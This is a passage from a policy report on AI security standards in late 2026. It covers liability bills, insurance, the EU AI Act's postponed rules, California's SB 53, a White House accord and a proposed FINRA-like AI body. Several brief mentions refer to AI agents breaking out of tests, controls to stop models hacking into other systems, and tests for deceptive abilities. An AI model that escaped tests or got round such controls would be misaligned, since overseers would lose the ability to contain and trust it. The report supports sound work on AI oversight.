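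Members of Congress have proposed different ways to fill the gaps. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

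These two bills would give companies different reasons to follow a standard. Under a rule of reasonable limits, a company has a strong reason to follow a published standard, because a court will probably accept compliance as evidence in its favor, but less reason to do more. Under strict liability, which Trahan's draft would impose, compliance does not excuse the company, so it benefits from a standard only as far as the standard prevents harm. Strict liability would therefore be the better test of whether a standard is worth following, but it could also make developers withhold useful products or pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent.

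A separate Senate draft would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, the draft could also displace state safe harbours for AI. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were preparing further proposals for after they take control of Congress in January.

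Liability is a weak deterrent for companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. A start-up with $3 million in assets can lose only $3 million, even if a breach causes $20 million in damage. The control in the example would save the start-up at most $120,000 a year, so it would not spend $500,000 on it, however strict the law. Large developers have more to lose, but the worst failures could still cost more than any company is worth.

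### What insurers can add

Insurance can turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into an annual premium, with a discount for better security. But insurers base premiums only on the losses they have to pay for, so the company in the example could expect a discount of at most $320,000 for its $500,000 control, unless the law made it liable for more of the damage.

Some insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Policyholders without this cover still have a reason to be careful, but they may be unable to pay victims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has instead combined insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This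 gives companies a direct financial reason to meet a standard, although the start-up also profits from the use of the standard it writes.

Insurers have decades of records on house fires but very few on hijacked agents, so they can't yet be very confident about which controls deserve a discount. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk hard to spread. Where insurers will offer cover, a legislature could require companies that deploy high-risk agents to buy enough of it to compensate victims. The start-up with $3 million in assets would then pay a premium based on the full $20 million of damage, which would make the control worth buying.

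## When do governments make standards binding, and what follows?

Governments usually make security standards binding after repeated failures, or because one failure could harm many people outside the company. By December 2026, the European Union and California had both imposed security duties on developers of the most capable AI models, but neither required them to meet a particular technical standard. The EU had also postponed its security rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards meant to explain those rules weren't ready.

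### How a European standard gains legal effect

European product law sets a goal and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. Take a company that sells software for screening job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk:

1. Article 15 of the Act requires the software to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The article names threats such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't say which defences are enough.
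2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the detail, as it did for the AI Act in May 2023.
3. Experts draft a standard, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
5. If the company follows the harmonised standard, regulators presume that its software meets the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

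The standard remains voluntary. The company can protect its software another way, but it has to convince a regulator that its method is good enough. A fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Makers of facial recognition and other biometric systems have a further reason to follow a harmonised standard, because it lets them assess their own products instead of hiring an outside body.

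The presumption works like some American safe harbours, except that it applies to a regulator's requirements and does not protect a company from lawsuits by victims. It also shares their weakness, because a company gets the same presumption for following a poor standard as for following a good one.

### What happened when the standards were late

The Commission had wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, about 15 months before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and were still working on the standards a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. The resulting Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into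 force today* (2026), less than a week before the main high-risk rules had been due to apply.

One reason for the postponement was to let companies see the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives much the same reason. Other parts of the Act went ahead. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reported that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, would still get its full powers on 2 August 2026. The amendment also banned more uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

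| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 15 | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
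| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The maker of the recruitment software therefore has no duty under Article 15 for another year, although data protection law still requires it to keep applicants' records secure. The delay is understandable, because a company that had to guess what "appropriate" security meant might have spent a lot on the wrong things. But it also gives companies that dislike a law a reason to draft its standards slowly, and many of the experts on the drafting committees work for companies that the law will bind. The final amendment weakens that incentive by setting fixed dates, whereas the Commission had first proposed to make the start depend on when the standards were ready.

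If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. That would be quicker than waiting for national votes, but the Commission has far fewer security engineers than the companies on the committees do.

### The code of practice as a substitute

The Act's security duty already applies to the largest general-purpose models. It covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must adequately protect these models and the physical infrastructure they run on. No harmonised standard explains this duty, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

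A developer that signs the safety and security chapter first sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders without state backing, such as criminals, and the developer's own staff. The developer then commits to measures that would achieve the goal. For unreleased weights, these include encrypting the files, keeping a register of every device that stores them, and regularly reviewing who has access. Outside experts must test the defences where the developer's staff lack the skill. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code exempts any model less capable than one already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

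Each signatory has to write all this up in a framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the code.

The code is much more specific than Article 15, but companies can decline to sign. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The AI Office has been able to fine developers only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will interpret the code or the underlying duty.

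### California and New York make developers keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires less. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with very large amounts of computing power and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, have annual revenue above $500 million.

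Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must cover cybersecurity practices, and the developer must review it every year. The statute mentions protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The developer must then do what its framework says, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

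Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no more than 50 employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model. If 200 can, the developer has broken the law, even if nobody steals the weights. If it promised only "strict access controls", the attorney general would find a violation much harder to prove. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, unless customers, investors or the state press for precise ones.

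New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

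Outside standards have only a supporting role. A developer in California must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but the law doesn't name a standard it must meet. Developers' choices vary widely, so an outsider can't simply compare scores to find out which company protects its model weights best. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a review which found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on sources including NIST's control catalogue, an accountants' scheme for auditing service companies, NSA guidance and ISO/IEC 42001.

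The main objection to SB 53 is that nobody routinely checks whether developers keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. It adds that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required audits.

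*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report published about a year after SB 53 passed, defends the law's approach as a way to collect evidence. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the results, which government bodies can then verify. That verification is still weak. The report finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Basic choices remain open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

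These are recommendations more than results, and they don't show whether SB 53 has made any developer more secure. Some of the report's writers also have ties to the subject. One now works for Anthropic, and another works for the California emergency office that receives reports under the law.

### How other American sectors enforce security

Older industries have decades of experience with binding security rules. Mitch and colleagues looked at schemes in several sectors to learn from that experience. They count seven schemes but list eight, including two that apply to government suppliers, FedRAMP and the Pentagon's contract clause on cybersecurity. The table covers the other six.

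| Sector | Main worry | Form of the rules | What the RAND study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Malfunction or sabotage | Licence conditions | Inspectors concentrate on operators with repeated or serious problems |
| Chemicals | Theft or sabotage near people's homes | 18 outcomes, with each site choosing its methods | The government's legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Electricity | One weak utility disrupting the grid | Mandatory standards that industry drafts and government approves | Some firms did not fully follow the earlier voluntary rules |
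| Health care | Leaks of patient records | Fixed rules combined with risk assessments | Too few investigators |
| Payment cards | Fraud | 12 detailed requirements from an industry council | Some scanning tools missed known weaknesses |
| Contractors with classified files | Leaks of secrets | Detailed procedures | One security manager found clear rules easier to follow |

The best evidence for making rules binding comes from the electricity sector. A blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people and led the industry to set up a body to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully comply. The body itself asked for legal powers, and after a larger blackout in 2003 Congress allowed it to penalise violations.

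A legal duty still achieves little if nobody checks compliance. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards. The scheme covers more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point fell to 60 people, or about one for every 16,000 organisations. Frontier AI is easier to check because it has only a few developers. A team of 60 could inspect each of them closely, if the government could hire people who understood the systems.

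The study also compares rules that prescribe a method with rules that prescribe an outcome. Requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus, where locks on one building would do more. Rules about outcomes allow for such differences, but an inspector then has to judge whether each organisation's security plan is good enough, and small organisations may struggle to write one. Large AI developers can write one, but it is hard to find somebody outside the company who can judge it.

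Shared requirements also reduce the competitive risk of spending time on security. A developer that wants to spend three months improving its security may fear that a rival will use the time to overtake it. If both have to do the work, neither falls behind by doing it. This argument is weaker when a strong competitor operates in a country without the requirement.

Mitch and colleagues also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, mainly about which protections AI developers find hardest and where the government could help. The interviews used five security levels for model weights that other RAND researchers had defined in 2024:

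- **Level 1** should stop amateurs.
- **Level 2** should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- **Level 3** should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.
- **Level 4** should stop routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5** should stop those states even when the theft is a top priority.

The EU code requires every signatory to plan for attackers at roughly level 3. A binding rule could change the most by requiring protection beyond that level. Companies have little commercial reason to provide it, because protection against a determined state is very expensive and much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

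The study rates four approaches for AI. Mandatory government standards rate highest on security and likely compliance but impose the greatest burden. Self-regulation imposes the least burden but rates lowest on the other two, and purchasing rules and an industry certificate fall in between. These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data on breaches to say which existing schemes produced the best security, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI companies. Their evidence is therefore stronger on what makes organisations comply than on whether compliance prevents attacks.

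### Mandatory standards in China

Chinese law can make a technical standard binding directly. A company can't sell a product that fails a mandatory national standard. Unlike a European company, it has no right to show that another method works just as well. The law reserves mandatory standards for matters like health, property and national security.

GB 45438, the best-known mandatory standard for AI, has required online services in China since September 2025 to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible notice and metadata in the file. The standard became binding about a year after its public draft, and the EU's labelling duty started 15 months later.

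GB 45438 belongs to a series on cybersecurity, but the labels it requires do not protect models from attack. The requirement is also simple, because a video either carries the label or doesn't. The standard is therefore good evidence that a government can quickly impose a rule that is easy to check, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same with rules for guarding model weights or restraining agents.

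### Proposals for federal standards in the United States

Several American proposals in the autumn of 2026 would give federal standards legal force. Incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of tests had increased pressure on Congress. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards and to require independent audits.

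The Senate draft would instead create a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan added that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Such a law could work without a standard, but the secretary would then have to decide case by case what "reasonable" means.

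Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October. Under these principles, NIST would write and regularly update measurable standards for AI that could cause a catastrophe, and no covered model could be released before an independent audit (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that the plan had no legislative text and its penalties were undecided. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Cantwell may soon be able to turn the plan into a bill.

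The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a joint letter from Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, that starts with more modest requests. The senators asked the White House to speed up NIST's work on AI standards and give CAISSI enough money and expertise. They also called for independent testing by CAISSI, the national laboratories and qualified private testers. The two parties may agree more easily on improving standards than on making them compulsory.

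*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, has the most detailed plan for enforcement. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, and check that the safeguards match the hazard and protect the model from theft. The paper also proposes stricter testing of military AI and penalties for contractors that conceal serious risks.

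The examiners look like the strongest part of this plan, since they would provide the verification that SB 53 lacks. The hazard scale is harder to make work. The paper models it on the government's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds. An inspector can measure that, but tests of what an AI model can do are much less reliable. Six months also seems optimistic, since NIST took 14 months to produce an outline for one of its five AI overlays.

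The proposals also differ on whether a federal law should replace state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help only if it did, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The advocacy groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. A single rule would save developers some work but make the whole country's protection depend on an agency whose priorities change with the president.

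### Do binding rules freeze a fast-changing field?

Opponents of regulation often argue that a binding standard will be out of date almost as soon as it takes effect, and the Pentagon's experience supports them. NIST published a new edition of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Pentagon told suppliers to keep following the previous one, from 2020. Its certification rules still use that edition's 110 requirements. A federal regulation that adopts an outside document normally has to name a specific edition, so a newer one has no legal force until the government changes the regulation.

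The chemical sector is a more ambiguous case. Mitch and colleagues cite an official review which found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and that some plants no longer considered it relevant. But officials could have rewritten this guidance without going to Congress. They neglected it, which can happen with both voluntary and binding documents.

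Legislatures can also change laws quickly. The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, and Colorado replaced its AI law before the main duties began. Both changes gave companies more time or lighter duties, so quick amendment doesn't guarantee that a law will keep up with new attacks.

An old requirement is most harmful when it forces companies to use a poor method. If it only sets a minimum, companies can still do more. The payment card standard is quite detailed, but it lets a company use a different control if the company can show that the control achieves the same objective. The EU code has a similar provision. Even OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require security measures now and strengthen them as models become more capable. OpenAI would have to follow such rules, although large developers can afford them more easily than smaller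 rivals.

SB 53 avoids most of the problem because it requires developers to have a framework but lets them decide what it contains and change it at any time. But a developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A legislature could close this loophole by letting developers change their methods freely but requiring a regulator's approval before they lower the level of protection.

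## Can AI companies set and enforce standards under government supervision?

Instead of writing binding rules itself, a government can supervise an industry body that writes them. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, and American stockbrokers have belonged to one for decades. In 2026 the largest American AI companies accepted more government testing, promised to hire outside auditors and began planning a similar organisation. By early December, they had not given any industry body the power to fine them or stop a release.

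### Testing by agreement

NIST's AI centre signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the testing will take place in classified environments.

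Access to models before release helps the government more than it helps the committees that write standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. Classified testing makes publication even less likely, so the committees may never learn which safeguards failed. Testing a model also reveals little about who inside the company can copy its weights.

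### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 went a step further. The White House gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, and a classified test of the model's hacking abilities sets the threshold.
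2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company might get early access, for example, so that it can find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals have a similar tool.

The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

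The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could go undetected if developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems would be attractive to attackers because they would hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. This exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall copies of an open one. The exemption does less harm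 as long as open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

There is good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train their models to do well on a published one. But the procedure doesn't need the same secrecy. An attacker would learn very little from the deadlines, the grounds for a decision or the way to contest it, and without this information a customer or a smaller developer can't know what the framework requires.

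### Has voluntary testing become a licence?

Ten days after the order, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models early, a choice developers had previously made.

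*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. A developer that has just watched the government force a rival's product off the market can't treat the next request as optional. When Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, the framework was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models.

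People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns.

The administration disputes this, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. The evidence is also fairly thin, mainly one forced withdrawal and one request that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's limited release was also brief. Conner cites a report from 8 July, 12 days after that release, that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. But a company that can launch only after a green light is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, so Conner's description seems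 fair for the summer of 2026.

It was a licence without the features that make licensing tolerable, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly block a formal permit system because the order cites no law that would authorise one. Informal pressure avoids that problem, because a developer that agrees to a request has no official decision to challenge in court. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review.

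The companies disliked the uncertainty too. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Complaints about improvised interventions helped produce the proposals for an independent regulator.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

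- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

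Large banks manage risk in a similar way. This makes it harder for one executive to hide bad news, because the auditor reports to directors who do not run the product. But the accord's two pages give the auditor little to check against. An auditor of a defence supplier has 110 requirements to check, while an auditor under the accord has to work out what good controls look like or ask the company. Each company can also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, as the Pentagon's suppliers can.

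The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* lists the same six but uses xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with NIST.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The export controls in June made his displeasure a real deterrent, but it depends on his priorities at the time, not on whether the company met a standard.

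### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to deal with AI's risks. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who took over the government's personnel office that year.

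Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, so the conclusions will reach a Congress under new leadership. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for developers to report incidents. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

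Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the Force at its launch. This was odd because the Force was supposed to coordinate with critical infrastructure operators, which CISA works with every day. The June order had made CISA one of the agencies in charge of the testing framework. CISA's absence could matter for standards, because much of what a hospital or water utility knows about a failed AI product would normally reach the government through CISA.

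Developers must also satisfy several officials. NIST describes its AI centre as industry's primary point of contact for testing, but the NSA decides which models the June framework covers, and the Force oversees the accord. A self-regulatory organisation appeals to companies partly because it would give them one set of tests and one place to dispute them.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Congress laid its legal foundation in 1938, when it allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and police their members. Suppose a firm's salespeople push risky investments on pensioners because the commissions are high:

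1. **Membership.** The firm already belongs to FINRA, because federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join.
2. **Rules.** FINRA has a rule against such sales. It drafts its rules and files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them.
3. **Examinations.** FINRA's staff examine the firm's records, emails and complaints. They visit riskier firms more often.
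4. **Penalties.** FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend the salespeople or bar them from the industry. In serious cases it can expel the firm.
5. **Oversight.** The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA itself and can change its rules.

Members' fees pay for most of this. To limit the industry's influence, FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry representatives.

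Self-regulation by brokers depends on compulsory membership. A broker pays a $5 million fine because it would otherwise have to leave the business. If a voluntary AI body fined a member $5 million for releasing a model before its tests were complete, the member could resign without paying and keep selling the model.

### What an AI version would include

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* traces the current plans to a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House was reviewing it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea.

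| | FINRA | Treasury's plan, as reported in July | Hassabis's proposal, the basis of the companies' project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Not reported | Voluntary at first, later a condition of deploying a model in the US |
| Rules | FINRA writes them; the SEC can reject them | AI and financial companies help to set standards | A body with independent technical experts develops tests with federal agencies and national laboratories |
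| Examinations | Inspections of firms' records and conduct | Undecided | Tests of models for up to 30 days before release |
| Penalties | Fines, bans and expulsion | Not reported | Eventually, exclusion from the US market; no fines reported |
| Supervisor | SEC | SEC, but with an undecided role | Federal government |
| Funding | Members | Undecided | Mostly industry |

The Treasury's plan is too vague to judge. When Claims Journal ran Bloomberg's report, Trump had not yet seen the plan, and it could still change. Putting an AI regulator under the SEC would give it a supervisor that has long experience with self-regulation but knows little about how to test a language model.

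Hassabis's proposal is clearer, and its later stage would give the body power over companies, because exclusion from the American market would hurt them more than any likely fine. But a private group can't impose that penalty by itself. Congress would have to pass a law, or the administration would have to stretch an existing power, as it did with export controls. It is also unclear who would decide that the voluntary stage had succeeded, and companies that like it could keep finding reasons to prolong it.

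The plan's tests would check a model for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, but they would not cover the developer's own security, and fines would not fix that gap. A developer could pass every test and still let hundreds of employees copy its model weights. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm itself, and an AI body would likewise need to go beyond testing models and inspect developers' networks, access records and buildings.

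### Can a private body do what the government can't?

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, sets out the case for delegating standards to an industry body in a paper that Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The case is that the government has few AI experts compared with the developers, its procedures are too slow or too arbitrary, and existing public institutions are badly placed to make the large investments that testing needs. An industry body could pay salaries that a federal agency can't, and could change a test in weeks. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* similarly argues that standards from practitioners adapt better than a licensing system and are less likely to shut out new competitors.

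The last point is doubtful when the practitioners are the market leaders. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so his complaint is not neutral, but the danger is real. Six rich companies could agree on a test that costs $20 million to run. The expense would barely affect them but could keep a smaller developer out of the market.

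Writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The SEC's experience with investment banks offers some support. From 2004 it supervised the five largest American ones under a programme that they could join or leave as they chose. By the end of September 2008 one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to be bought and the other two had become bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work. Signatories to the 2026 accord commit to even less than the banks did under that programme.

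Public oversight has also failed. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest investment fraud in American history, even though FINRA had examined his brokerage and the SEC had received detailed warnings. A government supervisor helps only if its staff understand what they are supervising, and the shortage of such people is the main reason for wanting a private AI body.

#### Independence and access

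The Council on Foreign Relations is more favourable to self-regulation than Steele is, and focuses on how to design it. Its writers, who include former AI officials from NIST and the NSA, compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned fees from the companies whose securities they rated. A bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency, so agencies lost money by being strict.

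FINRA faces less of this pressure because it has thousands of members. If six AI companies shared the costs of a testing body equally and one left, the body would lose a sixth of its budget. To address this, the Council proposes splitting the body's work into three parts. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and a separate organisation would carry out the evaluations.

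This is the right place to draw the line, because a biased definition of "safe" would distort every test that relied on it. But the funding has to come from a neutral source, and public funding would face the same political pressure as NIST's budget. A compulsory fee fixed by law would be safer, since no company could threaten to withhold it. In 2002, Congress chose this method to fund the board that oversees company auditors.

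Access is just as important. The testers can currently see only what each developer agrees to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A body with guaranteed access to every frontier model before release would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its examinations could uncover something like a new way to break into a power grid, which no FINRA examination has ever done. The body would need strict security, and probably some staff with security clearances, before it asked for access to any model.

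In October the Council on Foreign Relations added that the six companies should admit banks and health companies that deploy AI, government laboratories and public interest groups to the body. These groups could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the body rejected their advice. Deployers would be especially useful, because they see failures that never appear in a developer's tests. Foreign acceptance is harder to arrange. Frazier suggests that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than the American government, whereas the Council expects European and Asian allies to hesitate over an American body with industry funding. The Council proposes letting the UK AI Security Institute participate, which would be an inexpensive way to find out whether other countries would accept the body.

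#### The constitutional problem

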